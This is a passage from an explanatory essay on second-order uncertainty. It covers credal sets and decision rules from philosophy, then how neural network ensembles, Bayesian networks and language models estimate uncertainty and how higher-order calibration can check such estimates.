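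But an agent with such a large set can't learn. Suppose it finds evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. If the claim's probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, it now ranges from about 0.31 to 0.97. But a range from 0 to 1 would stay the same, however much evidence of this kind the agent found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that slightly narrower ranges can give reasonable results. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of credal sets.

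Defenders of single probabilities can instead account for the weight of evidence through resilience. Skyrms calls a probability resilient if new evidence would change it little. The slot-machine arm with a long record had a resilient probability, unlike the untried arm. A single probability function already determines how resilient each probability is, because it determines what the agent would believe after each possible result.

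The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resilience can't justify a preference for betting on the well-tested coin. This objection seems weak to me, because I doubt that a theory of belief should justify that preference. The toothpaste case is harder for the defenders, because an agent can say that its 54% is not at all resilient and still have no reason to have chosen 54% over 18%. But the width of a range isn't a reliable measure of the weight of evidence either. If two equally trustworthy witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the agent has more evidence than before they spoke, but its range may still be wide.

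### Three rules for choosing

An agent that can't average its probabilities needs some other way to choose. In the last section, option A was worth 10, and option B's average was either 4 or 18. Suppose now that the agent's credal set gives the 18 any probability p from 0.3 to 0.7. Add an option D whose average is 18 when B's is 4, and 4 when B's is 18. The expected utilities are as follows:

| Option | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
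|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| D | 13.8 | 11 | 8.2 |

Worst-case choice is the maxmin rule again, which philosophers also call Γ-maximin. The worst case is 10 for A and 8.2 each for B and D, so the agent must choose A. This rule gives every option a single score, so any two options are comparable.

E-admissibility is Levi's rule. It permits an option if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected utility of all the options. B is best when p is at least 0.5 and D is best when p is at most 0.5, so the agent may choose either. It may not choose A, which is never best. (Levi adds further tests for choosing among the permitted options.)

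Maximality, a rule associated with Walley, excludes an option only if some single alternative is better under every function in the set. It does not exclude A, because A is better than B when p is 0.3 and better than D when p is 0.7. The agent may therefore choose any of the three.

So worst-case choice requires A, the one option that E-admissibility forbids. But if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between B and D, all three rules exclude A, because that plan is worth 11 whatever p is.

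Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If a precise agent were indifferent between A and B, raising A's value from 10 to 10.5 would make it prefer A. Under maximality, the same increase leaves both options permissible, because B's value still ranges from 8.2 to 13.8.

Maximality can permit many options when ranges are wide. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that it permits a donor who cares about the distant future to choose either a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria or one that grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets may affect population growth, which could have large good or bad effects for centuries, and a wide enough credal set includes some probability functions that favour the first charity and others that favour the second.

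### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for credal sets is acceptable. Suppose somebody tells an agent in advance that it will get two offers, one immediately after the other:

- A bet against rain, which loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- A bet on rain, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets earns a $5 profit whether or not it rains. The agent cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and knows that it won't change its mind about rain between the offers. Elga thinks a rational agent in this position would never refuse both bets.

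If p is the probability of rain, the bet against rain is worth 15 − 25p in dollars and the bet on rain is worth 25p − 10. A precise agent should accept the bet against rain if p is below 0.6 and the bet on rain if p is above 0.4, so it should always accept at least one. But if the agent's range runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the bet against rain is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and the bet on rain anything from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility and maximality seem to make each bet optional, so the agent may refuse one and then the other.

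Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The agent could always act on the midpoint of its range, 0.45. It would then be willing to pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, but an exact price is no easier to justify than an exact probability. The agent could instead narrow its range to fit its choices. If it refused the bet against rain, its range would narrow to 0.6 to 0.8, so it would accept the bet on rain. But then just putting on a rain poncho rather than a suede jacket would make a person more confident of rain.

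An agent could also resolve to make its later choices fit its earlier ones. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about her winnings and is offered the bet on rain. Her possible winnings are the same whether she has just refused the bet against rain or was never offered it. So Elga thinks she can't be required to take the bet on rain in the first case but free to refuse it in the second.

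Elga allows that the evidence may permit many different probability functions, and requires only that a rational agent have one of them.

### Two replies

Chandler answers that an agent who chooses by worst case passes Elga's test if it looks ahead. If it refuses the bet against rain, it will also refuse the bet on rain, whose worst case is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. If it accepts the bet against rain, it will also accept the bet on rain, because accepting guarantees $5 while refusing leaves a worst case of −$5. The agent can foresee both results, so it takes both bets.

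Elga originally said that worst-case choice could permit refusing both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012), he accepts that his argument does not refute worst-case choice, but adds that this rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

Chandler's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will remember its first choice, choose rationally and keep the same beliefs about rain. He shows that, under the same assumptions, E-admissibility and maximality permit refusing both bets. Anyone who uses his reply to satisfy Elga therefore has to give up those two rules. Chandler himself doesn't insist on this. The agent never faces a direct choice between taking both bets and taking neither, so the usual ban on choosing an option that is certain to turn out worse doesn't apply.

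Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend the permissive rules. They think Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that an agent can reasonably refuse both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also point out that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable. Someone who can't rank a seaside holiday against a mountain one might swap a mountain holiday with free breakfasts for the seaside one, and then swap that for a mountain holiday without them. Few people would conclude from this that everyone must be able to rank all holidays.

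Under this reply, an agent who foresees every offer may still end up with less than it could certainly have had. I think Elga is right to count that as a defect, since the agent could have avoided it without giving anything up. But the permissive rules also allow the agent to take both bets. It could pick one probability function from its set and follow it in every choice, which E-admissibility always permits. It would then bet exactly like one of Elga's precise agents, and the two sides would disagree only about whether to call the chosen function its belief.

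### When evidence widens the range

More evidence can make a credal set less precise. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone paints a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. They take a claim you know nothing about and write it on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on heads. They toss the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

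Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 0.5. Now that the claim has landed face up, you know the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. If your probability for the claim ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, your probability for heads now has the same range. If the negation had landed face up, the range would have been 0.2 to 0.9. This is called dilation, which happens when every possible result of an observation would turn a precise probability into a range or widen an existing range.

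White thinks this shows that something is wrong with credal sets. If you know that your probability for heads is about to become a wide range whatever happens, it seems you should have the wide range already. The usual defence is that each function in the set still gives heads an average probability of 0.5 across the two possible results. For example, a function that gives the claim a probability of 0.8 moves to 0.8 for heads if the claim lands face up and to 0.2 if its negation does, and these results are equally likely. Functions that go up on one result go down on the other, but you can't see this from the two ranges alone.

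Pedersen and Wheeler argue in *Demystifying Dilation* that such examples look paradoxical only because they seem to involve independent events. If the visible side of the coin were independent of heads under every function in the set, dilation would be impossible. In White's example, the two are independent only under a function that gives the claim a probability of exactly 0.5. The visible side is therefore relevant to heads, although you can't say whether it makes heads more or less likely. This explains why the range widens, but it makes the width of a range even less useful as a measure of how little evidence an agent has.

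### Paying not to look

Dilation can also make an agent pay to avoid free evidence, as the maxmin agent did with the three-colour urn. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) describes two urns of ten balls each. Together they hold ten black balls and ten white ones, but the agent doesn't know how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin determines which urn a ball is drawn from. The agent may take a bet that wins 3 if the ball is black and loses 1 if it is white.

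The probability of black is exactly 0.5, because any surplus of black balls in one urn is matched by a shortage in the other. The bet is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black widens to a range from 0 to 1, and the bet's value to a range from −1 to 3. An agent that chooses by the worst case would then refuse the bet. It expects 1 if it doesn't look and 0 if it does, so it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out which urn was selected.

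Maximality gives a milder result. After looking, the agent may either take the bet or refuse it, and it can't predict which it will do. According to a probability function that puts all the black balls in the left urn, looking is worth 1.5 if the agent will bet only when the coin selects the left urn, and −0.5 if it will bet only when the coin selects the right one. Not looking is worth 1, which is between these values, so the agent may look or pay a small sum not to.

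Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. By Good's theorem, for each probability function in the set, some pattern of later choices would make looking at the evidence at least as good as not looking. Maximality permits that pattern, so not looking can't be better under every function. They add that the same holds for E-admissibility.

They started from the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational. They replace it with a weaker one, that a rule should never require an agent to avoid evidence, and argue that no plausible rule for credal sets can do better. Under the weaker principle, an agent could pay to stay ignorant every day of its life without breaking any rule. The worst-case rule does worse on this point, although it secured Elga's $5.

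### Putting weights back

Part of the trouble is that a credal set treats every function in it equally, including those the agent finds far-fetched. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that an agent should also rate each function's reliability, given the information behind it. As Elga describes their rule, the agent ignores the functions that aren't reliable enough and applies worst-case choice to the rest.

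Suppose the agent is again choosing between A and B, without D. The functions that put p between 0.45 and 0.55 are very reliable, and the others, which range down to 0.3 and up to 0.7, are less reliable. If the agent keeps only the very reliable functions, B's worst case is 4 + 14 × 0.45 = 10.3, and it should choose B. If it keeps them all, B's worst case is 8.2, and it should choose A. The agent therefore has to decide how much reliability to require before it can choose between A and B.

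In Hill's account of confidence, this decision depends on what is at stake. The agent has a series of credal sets, each inside the next. It is more confident that the wider sets include everything worth considering, and it uses a wider set when more is at stake. It might therefore choose B if the 10 and the 18 are pounds and A if they are thousands of lives. This answers Hill's complaint that a single maxmin set mixes an agent's tastes with its beliefs, because the series of sets represents the agent's beliefs and its choice of set for given stakes represents its caution. However, multiplying every payoff by the same number can now change which option is best.

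Weighted maxmin, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung have studied, gives each probability function in the set a numerical weight. The most plausible function has a weight of 1 and the others have less. For each function, the agent calculates how far each option is expected to fall short of a fixed standard and multiplies that shortfall by the function's weight. The agent then chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Suppose the set contains only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, and the standard is 18. Option A falls short by 8 under both, while B falls short by 9.8 under p = 0.3 and 4.2 under p = 0.7. With equal weights, the agent chooses A. If p = 0.3 has a weight of 0.5, B's largest weighted shortfall drops to 4.9 while A's stays at 8, so the agent chooses B.

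The standard from which the agent measures shortfalls can change its choice, just as the zero point mattered for moral theories. If p = 0.3 has a weight of 0.9, the agent chooses A when the standard is 18 and B when it is 30.

These weights behave much like second-order probabilities. When evidence arrives, the agent multiplies each function's weight by the probability that the function gave to that evidence, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Functions that predict badly lose influence, which also helps with belief inertia. The main difference is that the agent doesn't use the weights to average the functions into a single probability. Hill's account is less like second-order probability, because it needs only an ordering of the sets by confidence.

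Savage's question about the regress still applies to all three proposals, because an agent that can doubt a probability can also doubt a reliability rating, a confidence level or a weight. A plain credal set has the same problem with its endpoints. Under worst-case choice, the agent in the example prefers A to B if its range for p starts at 0.42, but B to A if it starts at 0.43. Someone who thinks the evidence is too weak to support an exact probability should be equally suspicious of an exact lower limit.

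The regress may also do more harm here than it did to an agent that averages. In Hume's long sum, each further level of doubt changed the answer less than the one before, so it was safe to stop early. But if an agent handles doubt about the edges of its set by including every function that might belong, the set can only get wider, and its worst case never improves. Unless the additions shrink quickly, the range will end up too wide to learn from.

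## What do ensembles and Bayesian neural networks measure, and what do they miss?

Earlier sections assumed that the agent already had second-order probabilities or a credal set. A machine learning system has to produce them, and a standard neural network doesn't. Such a network contains many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Given a photograph of an animal, it might output a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, but it doesn't indicate how firm the 0.9 is.

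Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in an estimate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Several popular methods represent epistemic uncertainty with a second-order distribution.

### Four ways to get a distribution over predictions

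The simplest method is a deep ensemble, which combines several networks, often five, that learn from the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different order, so their final weights differ. Given a new photograph, each network outputs probabilities, and the system averages them to choose an answer.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same photograph through the network perhaps ten times. Different units are off each time, so the outputs differ.

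A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed setting. It starts with a prior over the possible settings w, and Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior:

p(w | data) = p(data | w) × p(w) / p(data)

To make a prediction, the system draws several settings from the posterior and calculates the output under each. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight, to the posterior as closely as possible. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the most probable setting.

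An evidential network outputs a second-order distribution directly. Given a photograph of a cat or a dog, it might output the two numbers that define a Beta distribution for the probability of a cat, like the ones that described the slot-machine arm with the unknown payout rate. Training such a network is difficult because the examples have labels such as "cat" but never a correct Beta distribution. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) cites analyses which found that the training settings largely control how much epistemic uncertainty the network reports.

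### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Suppose the five members of an ensemble give these probabilities that the animal in a photograph is a cat:

| Photograph | Members' probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Odd angle | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 |

If each member has a weight of one fifth, each row is a second-order distribution, like Pearl's distribution for the gambler's coin. Both rows have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the blurred photograph and about 0.36 for the other. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes Bayesian neural networks and ensembles as equal weights on a finite list of predictions.

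The usual way to divide the uncertainty uses entropy, which measures how undecided a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) × log p(y)

where y runs over the possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is called a nat. Entropy is 0 for a certain answer and about 0.69 nats for a 50–50 one. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between them.

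For the blurred photograph, all 0.69 nats are aleatoric. For the odd angle, the members' entropies average 0.40 nats, which leaves 0.29 as epistemic. This difference is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is how much somebody would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which member was right. A bet on a fair penny has 0.69 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, while Savage's trick penny, which always lands the same way, has the reverse.

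When the network predicts a number, each member usually outputs a mean and a variance, and the split becomes

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic one. If five members predict that an option is worth 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, each with a variance of 4, the aleatoric part is 4, the epistemic part is 2 and the total is 6.

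This formula misses the second-order uncertainty in the running example, which was doubt about the error bar. Suppose one member predicts 11 with an error bar of 2, and another predicts 11 with an error bar of 8. The average variance is still 34, and because the means are identical, the formula attributes all of it to randomness in the outcome. The entropy version gives an epistemic part of about 0.25 nats out of a possible 0.69, so two standard definitions of epistemic uncertainty can disagree about whether an agent has any.

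### What the members have in common

The outputs of all four methods have the form of a second-order distribution. But the spread of a deep ensemble measures only how much the prediction varies across networks trained from different random starts, which may be very different from how wrong the prediction is likely to be.

Suppose an agent has 25 readings of an option's value, each with an error bar of 5, and trains five networks to output the best single estimate. If training works, every network outputs the average of the 25 readings. The networks agree, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero. But the average has an error bar of 5/√25 = 1, because a different 25 readings would have given a different average.

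Jiménez and colleagues call the variation between training runs procedural uncertainty and the variation between possible datasets data uncertainty. The total variance of a prediction is the sum of the two:

variance = (average variance between runs on the same dataset) + (variance between datasets of the average prediction)

A deep ensemble estimates only the first term. A bootstrap ensemble, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, is meant to capture the second as well. In the example, it would produce five slightly different averages, with a standard deviation of about 1. But resampling only reuses existing readings, so the ensemble may provide no information about cases missing from the original sample.

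A correct Bayesian calculation also includes this uncertainty, even though it conditions only on the data the agent has and ignores data it might have had. Starting from a flat prior, the exact posterior for the 25 readings also has a standard deviation of 1. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation can lose this uncertainty because they often cover only one of many regions of good weight settings.

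Jiménez and colleagues think bias is an even more basic problem. Designers restrict a network during training, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping early, so that it doesn't memorise noise. This regularisation can also prevent the network from learning the true pattern, and it pushes every ensemble member's predictions in the same direction.

To see what happens to such an error, suppose a network outputs a mean m and a variance v for each input. Training usually minimises the average of

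(y − m)²/(2v) + ½ log v

where y is the observed value. For a fixed m, this is smallest when v equals the average of (y − m)². If the observations scatter around a true mean f with variance σ², that average is

v = (f − m)² + σ²

The network's own error therefore ends up in its estimate of the noise. Suppose options of some kind are worth 6, observations of them have a variance of 1, and all five members predict 11. Each member's variance estimate will be 26, which is the squared error of 25 plus the true variance of 1. The members' means are identical, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero. An engineer who relied on this split between noise and epistemic uncertainty would conclude that the outcomes were very random and that the variance couldn't be reduced, although a better network would reduce it from 26 to 1.

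### A curve with an easy half and a hard half

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on artificial data where they knew the truth. The inputs x lie between 0 and 1, and the outputs are

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of x². Below about x = 0.4 the curve goes up and down more than seven times, with almost no noise. Above 0.4 it is smooth, but the noise grows. A method that separated the two kinds of uncertainty properly should report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

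On the left, a deep ensemble's predictions missed the true curve, but its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low and its noise estimate was far too high. With more data, the noise estimate improved on the right, but on the left the ensemble became more confident and still attributed its error to noise.

To find out how much the predictions really varied, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 separate datasets and trained ten networks on each. They compared the variance of these 200 networks with the epistemic variance that each method reported:

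| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reference networks | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Bayesian network, Laplace | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Bayesian network, Monte Carlo sampling | 2.131 | 0.378 |

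With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's estimate of epistemic variance was about a sixth of the real variance. These figures exclude bias. The ensemble's predictions were off by 0.147 on average, which is about 0.022 when squared, three times its estimate of epistemic variance.

Jiménez and colleagues say that the estimates fall systematically below the reference. This holds for both ensembles and for dropout, but the variance estimates from two of the Bayesian networks were far too high. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high estimates to a failure to learn the curve at all. They advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, but the Laplace and sampling results suggest that the estimate isn't always a lower bound.

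The networks in this experiment were small, and the curve was chosen to be awkward. But a much larger experiment also found that ensembles trained on one dataset can be misleading. For *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 neural operators. These are networks that take in a whole function and output another, and engineers use them in place of slow physics simulations. In one test, the researchers trained each type of network from 15 random starts on each of 50 datasets. They then checked whether they could use the 15 networks from a single dataset to predict the error level that 80% of all 750 networks would stay below.

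The error estimates were mostly accurate for average error over many test functions, as long as the training data sampled each output function finely enough. They were often inaccurate for individual functions. They were off by more than 10% for 11% of test functions with the best type of network and for 65% with the worst, though the best networks had such small errors that being off by 10% hardly mattered. Estimates for individual functions were generally better on a second, two-dimensional problem.

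An agent choosing between options needs to know how reliable each individual estimate is, because it will act on its estimate for one of them. Yen and colleagues mention an engineer who picks the design with the best predicted performance, which may be a design for which the network's predictions are very unreliable. This is the optimizer's curse again, and correcting for it requires an error bar for each design.

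### Unfamiliar inputs and the log M limit

*Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026), another position paper, argues that disagreement among ensemble members is a poor way to detect inputs unlike the training data, partly because the size of the ensemble limits the disagreement. Many people hope to use disagreement for this purpose.

Suppose an ensemble has M members with equal weights. For any answer y, the average probability can't be higher than the highest probability any member gives, and it can't be lower than that highest probability divided by M. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over the answers gives

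L ≤ H(average prediction) ≤ L + log M

where L is the average of −log(highest probability any member gives to y). Combining M members can therefore add at most log M to the entropy, which is 1.61 nats for five members. The epistemic part has the same limit, because finding out which of five equally likely members is right can't provide more than log 5 nats of information. An ensemble reaches the limit if each of its five members is certain of a different answer.

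A hundred members would raise the limit to 4.6 nats, but with ten possible answers the entropy can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however large the ensemble is. The variance version has no such limit, because members' predictions of a number can be any distance apart. The limit therefore matters less for value estimates than the other failure Aldomà and colleagues describe, where every member gives the same confident wrong answer. More members wouldn't help with that, and they may not help with the limit either, because *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports that large models whose members implicitly share weights can behave like much smaller ensembles.

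Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They then tested the networks on a mixture in which one image in five showed a house number. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty wasn't systematically higher than that of the familiar images. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain images to raise accuracy on the rest, ranking images by epistemic uncertainty worked worst, and ranking them by aleatoric uncertainty worked better.

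These networks were simple and classified only about 68% of familiar images correctly. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with ensembles that were right about 93% of the time. A randomly chosen house number had a higher epistemic score than a randomly chosen familiar image about 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So disagreement can be a useful warning if the networks are accurate. Monte Carlo dropout scored only 51%, probably because its predictions varied too little. For both types of ensemble, total uncertainty distinguished the two kinds of image better than the epistemic part did, which supports the claim that the epistemic part has no special sensitivity to unfamiliar images.

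There is also a theoretical reason to expect these methods to miss some unfamiliar inputs. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) mentions the argument that their epistemic uncertainty concerns an input's label, which is a separate question from whether the input belongs to the training distribution. For example, five networks trained only on cats and dogs might all confidently classify a fox as a dog. Aldomà and colleagues want systems to estimate how probable the input itself is, but they accept that this is hard. Models that estimate such probabilities have sometimes assigned higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

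### Networks that output sets

Some researchers think the remedy is to stop weighting the candidates and use a credal set instead. A simple way to build one is to take the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives to each answer. For the photograph from an odd angle, the probability of a cat would range from 0.1 to 0.9.

Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by treating the same predictions as a distribution and as a credal set. They used six kinds of network and three measures of uncertainty for each treatment. Neither treatment was consistently better. On the house-number test, the best credal measure, which grows with the number of answers the set leaves open, scored 83% on average, while mutual information, which is calculated from the distribution, scored 77%. But the most widely used credal measure scored 78% and came last on several other tests. In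 deciding which CIFAR-10 images to leave to an expert, the measures differed by less than one percentage point. The choice of measure often mattered more than the choice between a distribution and a set.

Other credal methods change the training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a technique that prepares networks for unfavourable shifts in their data, and finds that it gives better epistemic estimates than different random starts do. This at least gives the members a relevant reason to differ. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to reproduce an ensemble's intervals. It detected house numbers 94% to 97% of the time, better than the ensemble did, and took about a fifth as long to run, but its stated probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Because the single network learned its intervals from the ensemble and never trained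 on house numbers, it is hard to interpret its higher score as a better measurement of what the ensemble didn't know.

A random-set network gives weight to groups of answers as well as to single ones. It might give 0.3 to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.6 to "cat or dog". The probability of "cat" then lies between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on how much of the 0.6 belongs to "cat". In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) reports that these networks are more robust than traditional ones and better at detecting unfamiliar data.

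These results are encouraging for detection, but a set doesn't remove a bias that all the ensemble members share. If all five members assign "cat" a probability of 0.9, the interval has zero width, even if a shared bias makes that number wrong. In the toothpaste example, someone chose the wider sets by considering how little the evidence supported, whereas the sets here come from disagreement among the members.

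### When the judgments are wrong

Nobody can observe the true values of options, so a network that estimates them usually learns from human judgments. This makes shared mistakes harder to notice, because a network that fits mistaken judgments shows no error, whereas a poor fit would show up as noise.

Suppose people consistently rate options like B at about 11, with a variance of 1, but these options are really worth 6. Five networks trained on the ratings will all predict about 11. Their estimated noise variance will be about 1, and their estimated epistemic uncertainty will be almost zero. More ratings from the same people would bring their predictions even closer together.

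An agent that used this agreement as its error bar could choose the wrong option. Earlier, options of this kind were usually worth about 6, with a standard deviation of 3, and B had a raw estimate of 11. If the members' predictions differ by only 0.5, and the agent takes that as the error bar, B's considered expectation is

6 + 5 × 9/(9 + 0.25) ≈ 10.9

and the agent will prefer B to A, whose considered expectation was 9.6. With either of B's original error bars, 2 or 8, it should have preferred A.

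Mistakes in the ratings do harm when they favour some options over others, as when people give higher ratings to answers that sound confident. A mistake that raised every option's rating by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking. Training each member of the ensemble on different people's judgments would reveal mistakes that only some people make, but not those they all share. Finding shared mistakes requires comparing the ratings with a source that doesn't depend on them, such as how the options turned out. The same limits apply to ensembles of reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs.

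### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model can also state its confidence in words, but whether this carries any second-order information depends partly on the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a typical prompt, in which the model sees its earlier answer and chooses one of ten classes, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). This gives one probability that the answer is correct. A model with sensible beliefs should choose the same class for heads on Pearl's ordinary coin as for heads on the gambler's coin, because the classes don't show how firm the probability is.

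Neuroscientists use "second-order" in a different sense, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies to language models. On a first-order account, a model's stated confidence only reflects the probabilities it gave to the tokens, or pieces of words, in its answer. On a second-order account, the model evaluates its answer separately, using partly independent information, so it could detect a mistake after making it.

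Some evidence supports the second account. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes research finding that models compute their confidence while generating an answer and store it for later use. The stored signals explained some differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. This suggests a separate evaluation, but not necessarily a second-order probability in the sense of Pearl's coins, because the evaluation could still produce a single number with no spread.

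Small models also make poor use of whatever information they have. According to the same paper, models with three to nine billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models on hard questions with ten possible answers. They answered 16% to 29% correctly, and in every model, stated confidence was further from accuracy than token probabilities were. These results may not hold for the much larger models that most people now use.

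Stated confidence may also partly reflect a model's style. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it can reflect how a model has learned to communicate, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that models imitate the expressions of certainty in their training text. A model trained on a lot of confident writing by doctors, for example, may sound confident about medicine. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how well models can assess themselves, reports that the results vary with how researchers measure confidence.

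One alternative is to ask a model the same question many times and see how often the answers match. This is closer to an ensemble, because each answer is a separate random draw. But every draw comes from the same weights and training data, so if the training text repeated a false claim often enough, the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

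## Can a model's second-order uncertainty be checked against data?

Anyone can check an ordinary forecast against a record. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days when a forecaster put the chance at 30%, and the forecaster's other figures match too, the forecasts are calibrated. A spread around that 30% is harder to check, because the record shows whether it rained, not what the chance of rain was.

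### Two labels for each scan

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use X-rays to illustrate the problem. A model predicts whether a bone will need a cast, and it assigns a probability of 50% to each scan in a large group. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, so that a doctor would be equally likely to say yes or no, in which case the model's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Or half the scans may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't tell which are which, in which case its uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

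If each scan comes with one doctor's label, half the labels are yes in both cases, however many scans there are. A second, independent label for each scan makes the difference visible:

| Two doctors' labels | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly yes, half clearly no |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 25% | 50% |
| One yes, one no | 50% | 0% |
| Both no | 25% | 50% |

Savage's trick penny likewise differed from a fair one over two tosses but not over one. In general, if the chance of a yes varies across the group with mean m and variance Var(p), the share of scans with two yes labels is m² + Var(p). If that share were 35% in the 50% group, the variance would be 0.35 − 0.5² = 0.10, and the standard deviation about 0.32.

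More labels per scan reveal more of the distribution's shape. Suppose the chance of a yes is 0.3 for half the scans in one group and 0.7 for the other half. In a second group, it is 0.5 for three quarters of the scans, 0.1 for an eighth and 0.9 for an eighth. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, and even three labels per scan can't distinguish them. With four labels per scan, all four are yes for 12.4% of scans in the first group and 12.9% in the second.

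Option B's doubtful error bar raises the same problem. Suppose an agent has many options like B. Either half the instruments have an error bar of 2 and half have an error bar of 8, or every instrument's errors come from the same fat-tailed distribution, which mixes the two. With one reading per instrument, the pattern of errors is the same in both cases. With two readings per instrument, both errors are larger than 8 about 5% of the time in the first case and about 2.5% of the time in the second.

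### Higher-order calibration

A second-order predictor gives each input a distribution over possible probabilities. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs that get the same distribution, the true label probabilities follow that distribution. For the 50% scans, it should predict a single probability of 0.5 if they are all ambiguous and an even mix of 0 and 1 if they are all clear-cut. Ordinary calibration requires only that the average predicted probability match the average true probability, so either prediction would pass in both cases.

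Nobody observes the true chances, so Ahdritz and colleagues also define a version that needs only k independent labels per input. A predictor is kth-order calibrated if, in each group, sets of k labels come out as often as it predicted. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration. As k grows, the possible gap between this version and the full one shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For yes-or-no labels, if a predictor is perfectly calibrated at k = 100, its predicted distribution of chances differs from the true one by at most 0.05 on average.

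Their main theorem is that, under the usual split of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, a higher-order calibrated predictor's aleatoric estimate for an input equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over that input's group. Its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of the group's true label distributions from their mean. The proof is short because higher-order calibration makes the predicted distribution over label distributions the same as the group's true one, so any average is the same under both. The theorem assumes nothing about how the data are generated.

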